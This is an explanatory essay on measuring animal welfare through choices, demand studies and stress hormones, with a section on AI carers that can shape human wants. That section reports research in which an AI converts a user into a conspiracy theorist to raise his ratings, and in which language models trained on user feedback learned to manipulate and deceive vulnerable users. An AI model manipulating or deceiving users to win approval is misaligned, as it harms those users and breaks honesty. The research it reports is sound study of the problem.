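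Warburton and Mason tested whether the sight of water triggers the wish to swim. They hid the resources behind screens at the point where mink had to choose. The mink worked less for toys they could not see, but hiding the water seemed to make little difference to their interest in it. This suggests that the desire does not depend on seeing water. However, the mink already knew the water was there, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have wanted it if they had never swum.

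It is unclear whether mink that have never swum suffer from the lack of water to swim in, but much clearer that most mink with experience of a pool will work hard to reach it. Even if a pool is a luxury rather than a need, it can still improve a mink's life. Vinke and colleagues report that young mink played more when they had a bath. A hedonist would count any pleasure in that play towards their welfare, whether or not they would have missed the bath.

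Kornum and colleagues argue that scientists make a value judgement when they decide what counts as a need, and they would give the animals the benefit of the doubt. A stricter definition makes it less likely that farmers will install pools that mink do not need, but more likely that mink will go without something important to them.

### The European decision on fur farms

The dispute has since become part of a political one over fur farming. More than 1.5 million people signed Fur Free Europe, a petition to ban the practice in the European Union, and the European Commission (2023) published its first response that December. It also asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) whether farmers could prevent or substantially reduce the main welfare problems in their current cages. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues,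 2025) sets out EFSA's opinion.

EFSA concluded that welfare could not be substantially improved without larger and more stimulating enclosures, though it had little evidence on how well these would work because no fur farms use them. Its summary of the opinion attributes the most important problems in all five species to small, barren cages that restrict movement and prevent foraging and exploration. The cages are also too small for many features that might help, including open water for some species. EFSA's conclusion holds whether or not mink need to swim, because mink without water also lack space and things to explore.

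The Commission missed its March 2026 deadline for deciding what to do. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* (2026), a leaked draft favoured welfare rules for each species over a ban, partly because of the economic effects on regions that still produce fur. By then, campaigners were also arguing that fur farms could spread dangerous viruses to people. In late September, Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau pour faire interdire les élevages* (2026) reported that the Commission had still announced nothing and that members of the European Parliament were pressing for a ban. Some countries have acted on their own. HERBIVORE CLUB's *Bulgaria Votes to Ban Fur Farming* (2026) reports that Bulgaria's parliament voted for a ban in November 2026, after the country's last fur farm had closed.

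### Cows at a weighted gate

Many dairy cows now live indoors all year. Choice tests had shown that cows often go out to pasture at night, but had not measured how much they value it. In *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017) trained 22 pregnant cows to push open a gate, then added 7 kg to it each day. At first the gate led to fresh feed after milking, when cows are especially keen to eat, and later it led to pasture.

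The heaviest weight each cow pushed averaged 37 kg for feed and 31 kg for pasture. The difference was not statistically significant, and 59 per cent of the cows pushed at least as hard for pasture as for feed. The cows pushed harder for pasture after the evening milking than after the morning one, which fits the earlier finding that cows prefer to be out at night.

The study's title makes a stronger claim than these figures support. The average for pasture was about 6 kg lower, and an experiment with 22 cows could miss a real difference of that size. Pasture can still matter to cows even if they value it less than feed. They had fresh feed in the barn while they were pushing to get out, so hunger does not explain their effort.

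In *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate* (2018), McConnachie, Smid and colleagues used a weighted gate to test whether cows value a mechanical brush. Cattle outdoors scratch themselves on trees, and a brush lets them reach the same parts of their bodies indoors. Ten cows pushed the gate to reach the brush, then fresh feed, then the same space without the brush, and then the brush again. They pushed about as much weight for the brush as for feed, and less for the empty space.

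The comparison with the empty space shows that the cows wanted the brush itself and were not just exploring, although three of them did work to enter the empty space. The apparent tie between the brush and feed is harder to interpret. Some cows kept trying to open the gate after it had become too heavy for them, so the heaviest weight they moved may reflect their strength more than their motivation. If a cow pushes as hard as she can for two things, they will get the same score even if she wants one far more. McConnachie and colleagues suggest making cows walk farther or press a lever instead, since strength would matter less.

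### What affects the price

How hard an animal will work for a resource depends partly on whether it can get the resource elsewhere. In a closed economy, the animal gets the resource only by working for it, while in an open economy it also gets some without working, for instance when a keeper feeds it after the test. A pig that expects to be fed in the evening has less reason to press a plate 30 times for a mouthful in the afternoon, so its demand for food may look elastic even though food is essential.

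This makes it risky to compare results from different experiments, or even from different parts of the same one. McConnachie and colleagues left the gate to the brush in place all day and added weight every three days. Doing the same with food would have left cows hungry for long periods, so they gave each cow one 15-minute chance a day to reach fresh feed. A cow that failed to reach the feed could expect to eat later, but she had to go without the brush if she failed to reach it.

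How hard an animal works for something can also depend on the task. Hens naturally peck for food but walk into new areas. Fraser and Matthews describe an experiment by Lagadic and Faure in which hens had to peck a key to make a motor enlarge their cage. A hen that rarely pecked might not have wanted more room, or she might have found it hard to connect pecking with space. The same doubt applies to the pig experiment, because pigs root for food with their noses, and pressing a nose plate may therefore suit working for food better than working for company.

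Seeing the reward can also affect how hard an animal works for it. Patterson-Kane and colleagues report that hens usually do little work for dust-bathing litter unless they can see it while they work. Experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much hens care about litter, depending on whether they hide it or show it. Neither result alone shows how much a hen in a bare cage misses litter.

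Deciding what counts as one unit of a resource is also difficult. Presses or kilograms provide a common measure of effort, but there is no common measure for the amounts received, such as a portion of food and a minute of company. If the researcher doubles the size of each food portion, the pig will probably press less for food, although food has become no less important to it.

Animals can also change how they use a resource when it becomes harder to reach. In an earlier mink experiment by Cooper and Mason, which Vinke and colleagues describe, the animals visited the compartments less often as the doors became heavier, but swam more often on each visit to the pool. People who live far from a shop similarly go less often and buy more each time. Counting only visits would make the mink's demand for swimming look more elastic than it was.

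Researchers can reduce these problems by offering all the resources in the same way, as the 2001 mink study did with its seven compartments. They can also include something essential, such as food, and something of little value, such as an empty space, to show what high and low scores look like. Even then, the ranking may depend on what the animals had to do to reach the resources.

### The value of having a choice

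Animals sometimes work for food when the same food is freely available beside them, a behaviour researchers call contrafreeloading. This complicates demand studies, which treat work as something animals would rather avoid. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, takes contrafreeloading as evidence that animals value effort and learning for their own sake. If so, an animal may press a lever partly because pressing it is interesting. This is unlikely to explain why a mink pushes the heaviest door it can manage, but when each reward takes little effort, it could lead animals to work more than they would for the reward alone.

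Franks also points out that, whichever task the researcher chooses, an animal in a demand study already has some choice and control before anything is measured. It has to learn how to get each resource, decide which ones to work for, and control when it gets them. The study can show how hard an animal will work for a pool or a nest, but it cannot easily show how much the animal values having choices at all, because even an experiment that tests whether it will work for more choices already lets it choose whether to work.

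This matters because many captive animals decide very little for themselves, and going from no choices to a few might improve their lives a great deal. Franks argues that demand studies are likely to underestimate this benefit, but she does not show how large it is.

Conditioned place preference, in which animals learn to link a place with an experience, could help because it requires fewer decisions. A researcher could let an animal switch a light on and off in one pen, and give it the same pattern of light in another pen without any control. If the animal later spent more time in the pen where it had controlled the light, even though neither pen now had a light it could control, it probably valued the control.

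The mink in the 2001 experiment could choose at any hour to swim, climb, explore a traffic cone or stay in the nest box. The weights they pushed show how much they valued the pool when they already had those choices. A mink on a farm has almost none of these choices, and the experiment did not measure how hard it would work to get some.

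## When choices are a poor guide to welfare

The mink worked harder for the pool than for any of the other compartments, which is good evidence that they wanted it. It is weaker evidence that the pool improved their lives. To get from a choice to a conclusion about welfare, a researcher has to assume several things about the animal:

- It can perceive the options, including whatever makes them good or bad for it.
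- It can foresee the results of its choice.
- It wants what it will like.
- It formed its wants in tolerable conditions.

How much each assumption matters depends on the account of welfare. Hedonists can use choices as a guide to welfare only if animals want what they will like. That assumption is unnecessary for someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants. Someone who equates welfare with healthy functioning must assume that animals choose what keeps them healthy, so perception and foresight matter most.

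### Perceiving the options

Many species of fish swim away from water polluted with copper before it harms them. But Fraser and Matthews report that fish generally do not avoid phenol and selenium, even at levels that injure or kill them. Presumably they never evolved a way to detect these pollutants. If a researcher offered fish a choice between clean water and water containing phenol, they might use both equally, as they would if both were harmless.

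An animal may also notice a difference between two options without connecting it to the harm one of them causes. Rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food that has a distinctive flavour, but not one that differs only in colour or pellet size. They can presumably see the difference, but they do not readily link feeling ill with how their food looked.

Animals can overlook benefits too. Franks cites an experiment that found no evidence that pigs were motivated to reach a rubber mat, although earlier work had shown that such mats help keep pigs at a comfortable temperature. The pigs may not have connected the mat with comfort, or the comfort may not have been worth the effort.

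Some wants are also much easier to test than others. A researcher can find out whether a zebrafish wants bloodworms by offering it some, but has no simple way to offer it good health. Franks warns that animals may therefore seem to care more about the things that are easy to test.

### Foreseeing the results

A trap-nest is a nest box that a hen can enter but cannot leave until someone releases her. She may spend several hours there after laying her egg, without food, water or other hens. Ian Duncan pointed out in 1978 that hens keep using these nests anyway.

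Duncan thought it unsafe to conclude from this that hens do not mind the confinement, or that they mind it less than they want a nest. He thought a hen entering the nest might be responding only to her urge to lay. He argued that animals cannot weigh the long-term consequences of a decision as people can, and cited evidence that they prefer an immediate reward to an equal or larger one later.

The hens may still foresee the confinement. Hens will work hard to reach a nest box, so a hen might go in even if she expects to be stuck for hours. A researcher could test this by offering experienced hens a trap-nest beside an identical nest that stays open. If the hens consistently chose the open nest, that would show they had learned about the confinement and disliked it, while equal use of both could mean that they did not foresee the confinement or did not mind it.

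Animals probably learn more easily about consequences that follow quickly. Rushen's sheep, which became reluctant to run towards electrical restraint, received the current as soon as they reached the end of the corridor. But a hen in a trap-nest gets hungry and thirsty long after she has decided to go in.

Fraser and Matthews illustrate the problem with a legend about Saint Francis of Assisi, who offered a fierce wolf a comfortable life inside the town of Gubbio. The wolf accepted and lived there happily for some time, but eventually fled in misery. It got free dinners at once but discovered the drawbacks of town life only later. Someone caring for people could at least describe such drawbacks before asking them to choose.

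### Wanting and liking

Even an animal that knows exactly what it will get may want something it will not enjoy. The evidence comes largely from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who began by studying how rats react to tastes. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how the experiments overturned his expectations.

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge measured pleasure from facial expressions. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats given a drug that blocked it should have shown less enjoyment of sugar, but their expressions did not change.

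Berridge and his colleagues then used a toxin to destroy dopamine in parts of the brain involved in reward. Rats that lost 98 to 99 per cent of it never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats showed the usual expressions of enjoyment. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their expressions were not just fixed reactions to sugar. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing more enjoyment of it.

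Berridge concluded in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that dopamine drives "wanting" but not "liking". The quotation marks distinguish these brain processes from conscious desire and pleasure. "Wanting" is a pull towards a reward, often triggered by a cue such as its sight or smell. "Liking" is the immediate positive reaction to the reward itself. The brain sites that can increase "liking" are small, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and dopamine does not activate them. The system for "wanting" is larger and more robust, which Berridge suggests may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

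Another experiment showed that "wanting" does not have to follow remembered pleasure. Rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a mouthful of water three times as salty as the sea. They found the taste disgusting and shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that caused a sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, they jumped on it and licked and nibbled it before tasting the salty water again. Rats short of sodium like very salty water, so in this case "wanting" drew them towards something they would now enjoy.

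People can also "want" things that give them no pleasure. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave so little cocaine that the users felt nothing. They said both buttons were worthless and they were trying them equally, but they pressed the one for cocaine more often. The reverse can happen in Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Some patients lose interest in rewards but still rate the taste of sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do.

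These findings matter for consumer-demand studies because how hard an animal will work for something is a measure of "wanting". The review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* notes that if a test of how much an animal enjoys food requires it to approach the food and choose to eat it, the result depends on motivation as well as pleasure. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, raising dopamine makes rats work harder for food, but manipulating dopamine does not reliably change "liking". A drug that raised dopamine might therefore make a mink push a heavier door without making its swim any more pleasant.

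Dawkins defines welfare as being healthy and having what one wants, and she judges wants by behaviour. This is a problem if animals can want things they do not enjoy. Rats will work eagerly for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain, so by her test they want it, but Berridge thinks it may give them little pleasure. If the rats stayed healthy, then by her definition the stimulation would count in favour of their welfare even if they did not enjoy it.

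*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out a rival theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in which wanting and liking are less separate. On this theory, genes or learning make something a reward, and the same reward both motivates the animal to seek it and produces an emotion when the animal gets it. Rolls argues that this is economical because evolution does not have to specify separately what to pursue and what to enjoy.

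Facial expressions are also uncertain evidence of felt pleasure, because they might occur without any conscious enjoyment. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* notes that sweet tastes produce the same expressions in rats without a functioning forebrain and in babies born without most of the brain. The ratings from Parkinson's patients help with this problem, because the patients could say how much they liked the taste.

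Berridge thinks that "wanting" and "liking" usually go together. The clearest cases of one without the other come from brain damage, drugs, electrodes and addiction, none of which applied to the mink. Their effort is therefore reasonable evidence that they enjoyed swimming, but the evidence would be stronger if they also showed signs of pleasure in the water.

Addiction is the most relevant exception. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system overreact to reminders of the drug for months or years, so that "wanting" grows while "liking" stays the same or declines. This happens only in vulnerable people, and most people who try heroin do not become addicted. Vinke and colleagues drew on addiction research when they suggested that having access to water makes mink want it. If swimming affected mink as drugs affect vulnerable people, we would overestimate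 how much they enjoyed the pool if we judged by the weights they pushed to reach it.

### Wants formed in bad conditions

Researchers in the 1960s found that rats were highly motivated to get opioids. Franks observes that someone might have concluded that opioids are part of a good life for a rat. But in 1978, Alexander and colleagues reported that rats living with companions in a more complex environment avoided the drug. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, so it is unclear how strong or general the effect is. The two kinds of housing also differed in several ways, including company and space, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

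If the finding is right, rats in bare cages may have sought opioids to relieve boredom or distress. Their choices would then be evidence of what was wrong with the cage. Opioids might still have made them feel better, but better housing would have removed their reason for wanting the drug.

Poor conditions can also suppress wants. Pigs and horses usually seek out sugar water, but studies cited by Franks found that it did not motivate animals in poor welfare. Some researchers use this loss of interest as an indicator of poor welfare, though a farmer might just think the animal does not care for sweet things.

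Franks gives the example of blue crabs that avoid a plastic cube dropped into their tank. Researchers might report that blue crabs dislike new things, or only that crabs kept in small, bare tanks dislike unnatural objects. The first reading would be a reason to keep cubes out of the tank, while the second might be a reason to improve the tank. Researchers can test the crabs in other conditions, but they first need some idea of which conditions are good for crabs. For a little-studied species, they may have been hoping to learn this from the choices.

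### Satisfy the want or treat it as a symptom?

When an animal wants something unusual, its keepers can either provide it or try to change whatever makes the animal want it. Franks argues that data on the animal's choices may not be able to show which option would be better for the animal.

She found, for example, that some rats did much more than others to keep their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat than bright light. These rats also spent more time with an unpleasant new object, presumably burying it, as rats do to defend themselves. They produced fewer droppings, a sign of lower stress, though their behaviour might seem anxious. We can't tell from these choices alone whether the rats that did less to protect themselves had no need to or were coping badly, in which case a keeper should try to restore their interest in safety.

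Researchers interpret exploration differently. Those who study animal personality treat boldness and shyness as ordinary differences between individuals. Others put an animal in an open space and take reluctance to explore as a sign of anxiety. To decide whether a shy animal needs more hiding places or treatment for fear, a keeper needs a theory of healthy motivation for that species.

Sometimes the keeper should both give an animal what it wants and treat the cause of the want. An injured animal may want a painkiller because it is in pain. Its want is a symptom, but that is no reason to withhold the drug while a vet treats the injury.

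The hardest cases are those where people created the desire. Franks asks whether a sow would have good welfare if scientists altered her genes to make her want to live in the kind of stall that confines pregnant sows. People have already bred farm animals to be less inclined to flee, and dogs to chase, herd or retrieve. On the desire account, the altered sow would do well in her stall. A hedonist would ask whether she enjoyed it, while someone who values a natural life would say that the farmer had removed her objection without improving her life.

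### Adaptive preferences in people

Philosophers and economists have long discussed a similar problem in people, whose wants can adjust to fit what is available. They call these wants adaptive preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was concerned with wants that shift this way without the person noticing. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what one can have, as someone might after an injury ends a sporting career.

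The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems realistic. If a government judged their welfare by whether they were satisfied, it would underestimate how badly off they were. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of severely malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as wrong.

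Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging lives partly by people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes capabilities as freedoms that people may or may not choose to use. In Sen's comparison, a fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but only the fasting person could eat well. This approach can identify deprivation even in people who have stopped complaining about it, though someone has to decide which capabilities matter.

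The idea of adaptive preferences can also make it too easy to dismiss what poor or oppressed people say they want, as the philosopher Serene Khader warns in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Choices that look like signs of a damaged will are often sensible compromises between bad options, and someone whose wants have adapted in one part of life may judge perfectly well in others. For example, a woman may give her husband the best food because she depends on his wages and has good reason to avoid a quarrel, not because she believes she deserves less. Her choice is then weak evidence of what she would want if she had her own income.

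Khader thinks some preferences formed in bad conditions do conflict with people's basic flourishing, and she does not rule out outsiders trying to change them. But she thinks outsiders should decide what to do together with the people concerned. The woman can explain why she gives up the food. An outsider who assumes she has been conditioned to do so might try to change her attitude and miss that she needs a wage.

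### A carer that can shape wants

A carer that judges its success by how many wants it satisfies can raise its score by giving people what they want or by getting them to want what they already have. The second is often cheaper. If a hundred people want to live by the sea, a carer could build them houses there or persuade them that the sea is overrated. Either way, none of them would be left with an unmet want to live there. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI could become very effective at satisfying wants that it has helped to create or narrow.

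Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers usually describe an AI's task as choosing actions that earn the highest total reward, where a fixed formula sets the reward for each action. In their model, the formula represents what a person wants, and the AI's actions can change it.

In their simplest example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates conspiracy theories and would rate being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them once makes him a believer, who rates being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100. The totals over three steps depend on which version of Bob does the rating.

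| Who rates each step | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

An AI that tries to please Bob at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the later gains outweigh his initial objection. Over *n* steps, showing him the theories scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which exceeds the 10*n* from leaving him alone from the third step onwards.

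A stronger objection would only delay this. If Bob initially rated the theories at −10,000, converting him would still produce a higher total rating after 113 steps, or less than four months at one step a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for an AI that can permanently change a person once. If the person's average rating would be higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. A carer responsible for someone's whole life would have a very long time to make up for low initial ratings.

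Even if the numbers are right, they show that Bob is better off as a believer only if 100 from the new Bob can cancel −100 from the old one, as if both used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute this, and also whether welfare over time is simply a sum. A hedonist might accept the conversion if the numbers measured pleasure, but in the example they measure how Bob rates what the AI does.

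Relying on a person's original wants would protect Bob, but it can fail elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that served this ambition would push him to write poetry, even after he had come to hate it. Original wants can also be bad. A therapy chatbot that stuck to its user's original wants might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the user would otherwise have outgrown.

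A carer cannot tell which changes are welcome just from the numbers for how strongly each version of a person wants each outcome. Carroll and colleagues use the same figures to describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She does not want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has started, she is glad that it did. Many people who would protect Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana, even though the two cases are mathematically identical. It might matter, for instance, that Diana's change of mind is based on how exercise really makes her feel, while Bob's is based on false beliefs.

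Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for an AI whose actions can change what people want. Each either allowed influence that seemed objectionable or made the AI too cautious. The most cautious goal permits an action only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it stops the trainer from nudging Diana. A more intelligent AI would not solve the problem, because the researchers already assume that the AI knows what each version of the person wants and how its actions would change them.

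In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing, and that any AI people use regularly will influence them anyway. They propose letting an AI try to improve people's lives, with limits on how it changes the people themselves. For example, it should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values, and the person should be able to approve of the changes in hindsight.

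Neither limit is enough alone. Bob would look back on his conversion with approval, because the AI has changed the standards he judges by as well as what he wants. And if someone craves cigarettes but wants to be healthy, a carer could end the conflict by weakening their wish to be healthy. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit how far an AI may shift a person's preferences and beliefs. Someone still has to set that limit, and one strict enough to protect Bob might prevent Diana's trainer or a good therapist from helping.

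Experiments with existing AI suggest that these incentives are real. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Nobody had instructed them to do this, but it was an effective way to get approval.

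Chatbot users sometimes approve of conversations that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential for such harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. The study mostly measured potential rather than actual harm, and some users may have wanted to hand over a decision. But a few who had sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, saying that the words were not really theirs.

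### When choices are still good evidence

Choices can mislead, but without evidence of what animals want, people have to imagine what they would want in the animal's place, which can also mislead. The Brambell Committee did something like this when it condemned the netting that hens turned out to favour slightly. Although Franks criticises studies of what animals want, she considers them essential for this reason.

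Choices that mislead in one case can still be informative in others. Fish that cannot detect phenol still protect themselves by avoiding copper. Researchers have also used further choices to correct misleading ones. For example, rats in better housing avoided opioids. Kirkden and Pajor conclude that tests of preference and motivation are powerful if researchers interpret them carefully and combine them with other measures. Fraser and Matthews argue that the environments animals prefer will often, but not always, promote their welfare.

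As a safeguard, Fraser and Matthews suggest offering animals the kinds of choice that their species probably evolved to make and that the individual is used to making. A sow's choice of a sheltered place to give birth deserves considerable weight, because her wild ancestors had to make the same choice and those that chose badly would have lost piglets. A fish's choice between clean water and an industrial pollutant deserves less weight, because its ancestors did not have to make that choice.

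The safeguard allows artificial options. Franks notes that rodents are strongly motivated to use running wheels, whether or not they live in captivity. Rodents evolved to run, even though their wild ancestors had no wheels.

An evolved want can mislead when conditions change. A taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce, but can make an animal ill when the supply is unlimited. Selective breeding may also have altered the wants of farm animals so that they no longer protect them. If an AI caring for people can shape their wants, it could influence even a choice as old as the species, such as whom to spend time with, and make that choice a less reliable guide to their welfare.

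Researchers can check whether a choice is good for an animal by letting the animal live with what it chose. If the choice is a good guide, the animal should be less frustrated and less stressed, and perhaps healthier. Fraser and Matthews complained in 1997 that few studies had looked for these effects, because most research on preferences was separate from research on health and stress.

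## Stress hormones and other bodily measures

A hen living in the pen she chose should show fewer bodily signs of stress than if she lived in the one she rejected. To test this, most researchers have relied on hormones as the measure of stress.

### From the brain to the adrenal glands

An animal responds to a threat at two speeds. Within seconds, nerves speed up its heart and prompt the adrenal glands, near the kidneys, to release adrenaline. The slower response starts in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, which releases a hormone that travels to the nearby pituitary gland. The pituitary then releases another hormone, ACTH, into the blood, and ACTH causes the adrenal glands to produce glucocorticoids.

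Biologists call this chain the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis. Glucocorticoid levels in the blood begin to rise within minutes. These hormones prompt the liver to make glucose for fuel, and they act on the brain and pituitary to limit their own production.

Stress hormones rise and fall even on an ordinary day. Cortisol in people peaks about 30 to 45 minutes after waking, and corticosterone in hens rises around the time of laying. A researcher who sampled one flock in the morning and another in the afternoon might therefore find a difference unrelated to the flocks' housing.

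### What each sample records

Researchers can measure glucocorticoids, or the products the body breaks them down into, in several materials. Each covers a different period.

| Material | Period it reflects | A common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | The last few minutes | Catching the animal raises the level |
| Saliva | Slightly later than blood | The subject has to cooperate |
| Urine | Several hours, or a day if pooled | Someone has to collect all of it |
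| Faeces | Some hours earlier | The delay differs between species |
| Hair | Weeks to months | Short episodes disappear into the average |
| Feathers | The weeks when the feather grew | A full-grown feather records nothing new |

In chickens, half of the corticosterone in the blood disappears every 10 to 15 minutes, so little of a brief rise remains after an hour. A blood sample can therefore show how a hen responded to something that has just happened, but it is a poor measure of her welfare over the past week. The hormone's breakdown products appear in the faeces about four hours after its level in the blood changes.

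Clow and Smyth, in *Salivary cortisol as a non-invasive window on the brain*, describe measuring cortisol in saliva as revolutionary because it let researchers study stress in people outside laboratories and clinics. Measuring hormones in feathers may be similarly useful for studying long-term stress in hens, according to Tilbrook (2020) in *Stress, health and the welfare of laying hens*, but hormone measurements in eggs have given varying results.

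Bird researchers also count white blood cells, including heterophils, which attack bacteria, and lymphocytes, some of which make antibodies. Glucocorticoids raise the ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes in the blood, so a high ratio suggests that a bird has been under stress. The ratio changes more slowly than corticosterone, so catching the bird affects it less, but infection can also raise it.

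Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. A resting heart speeds up and slows down slightly with each breath. Under stress it beats faster and more evenly, so variability falls. A watch can estimate variability all day from the pulse at the wrist, which is why many consumer devices now give a stress score.

### Arousal without valence

All these measures track arousal (how activated the body is) much better than valence (whether the experience is pleasant). Chasing prey, fleeing a predator, mating and playing all take energy, so a rise in glucocorticoids shows that the body is mobilising fuel but not whether the experience is pleasant.

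In *Time course of changes in egg-shell quality, faecal corticosteroids and behaviour*, Dawkins, Edmond and colleagues (2004) found this problem in hens. They put 16 pairs of hens in pens with a doorway to a second compartment. This compartment had a bare wire floor for half the pairs, and bark chips and a tray of sprouted wheat for the other half. Over five days, the hens with bark and wheat spent more time in the second compartment, so by that measure they had the better pen.

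They should also have had less of the hormone in their faeces, but their levels were somewhat higher, although the difference could have arisen by chance. The day of the experiment made more difference, with levels in both groups higher on the first day, just after the move, than on the fourth. Dawkins and colleagues suggest that hormone levels may have reflected the change of surroundings rather than their quality. They add that the two pens may have differed too little to affect the levels.

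Better surroundings might even raise glucocorticoids by making animals more active. Dawkins and colleagues cite a study in which pigs in an enriched environment had higher levels. But they note that in people and other primates only very intense exercise has this effect, and that trained ducks showed no rise when they exercised. They recommend recording how much animals move and eat alongside their hormone levels, to check whether energy use explains a rise.

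Normal or low cortisol levels are also hard to interpret. Miller, Chen and Zhou (2007), in *If it goes up must it come down*, pooled studies of chronic stress in people and found that cortisol tended to be high when the stress began and to fall over time. Someone under strain for years may therefore have the same cortisol level as someone who is doing well.

Lund and Jeppesen (1998), in *The relationship between stress, stereotypic behavior and physiological state in farmed mink*, describe earlier work suggesting that mink and other animals with many stereotypies, such as pacing, have low cortisol. Cortisol alone could therefore make the mink that pace most seem the calmest. Pacing might soothe them, in which case low cortisol would show that they are coping with a bad cage, not that the cage is good. Alternatively, very active animals might have low cortisol because their metabolism is faster.

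Lund and Jeppesen then compared six female mink selected for frequent stereotypies with six selected for few. They shut each animal in a trap for an hour a day for nine days. The bodily signs of stress declined in both groups as the animals got used to the trap, but the mink with frequent stereotypies had a stronger cortisol reaction, so they were not calm in every sense, even if their resting levels were low. With only six animals per group, the result is only suggestive. The earlier work had led Lund and Jeppesen to warn against breeding mink that pace less, because they might look calm but be under more stress. This experiment does not support that warning, since the mink with few stereotypies had the weaker cortisol reaction.

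### Testing the measures against hens' choices

Researchers had used choices and bodily measures together for decades but had rarely checked whether they agreed. Nicol, Caplen and colleagues (2009) checked this in *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens*. They housed 60 hens in three environments over 40 weeks, recorded more than 100 responses from each bird during each comparison of two environments, and tested which environment each hen chose.

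In a later paper, *Relationships between multiple welfare indicators measured in individual chickens* (Nicol, Caplen and colleagues, 2011), the team describes the housing more fully. One type of pen had a wire floor, one had wood shavings, and one had peat, two perches and a nest box. The hens spent 35 days in a pen before moving to the next, and lived in each type twice. The researchers took blood within a minute of handling a bird, analysed her droppings, measured her temperature with a thermal camera and filmed her behaviour. They also recorded how she reacted to mealworms and to strange objects, such as an inflated balloon.

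For each pair of pens, the researchers calculated how much a hen's readings differed between the two, then tested whether the difference was related to her choice. The hens disagreed about which pen was best, so the researchers could look for readings that went with living in a preferred pen, whichever pen that was. If all the hens had chosen peat, any effect of peat on the body would have looked like a sign of good welfare.

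In the pens they preferred, hens had:

- lower body temperature
- lower blood glucose
- a lower ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes
- a weaker response to new things
- better digestion of their feed
- more self-grooming.

Many indicators that researchers had accepted as valid had no detectable link with the hens' choices. The 2011 paper names two of these indicators. One is the resting level of corticosterone, which it calls the most widely used physiological measure in welfare studies. The other is tonic immobility, a standard test of fear based on a bird's tendency to lie still after being held on her side.

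In this experiment, hens were slower to approach new objects, such as a balloon, in the pens they preferred. Slower approaches were also associated with lower blood glucose and fewer heterophils relative to lymphocytes. These results were unexpected because researchers usually take a slow approach as a sign of fear. Hens in a dull pen may have had more reason to investigate the object. If so, breeders who select bold hens to reduce fear could be misreading the test.

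Grooming and other comfort behaviour was also associated with preferred pens, but was largely unrelated to the blood measures. Two indicators can therefore both be linked to choice but not to each other. This would make sense if welfare has several parts, and it means a good reading on one indicator cannot replace readings on the others.

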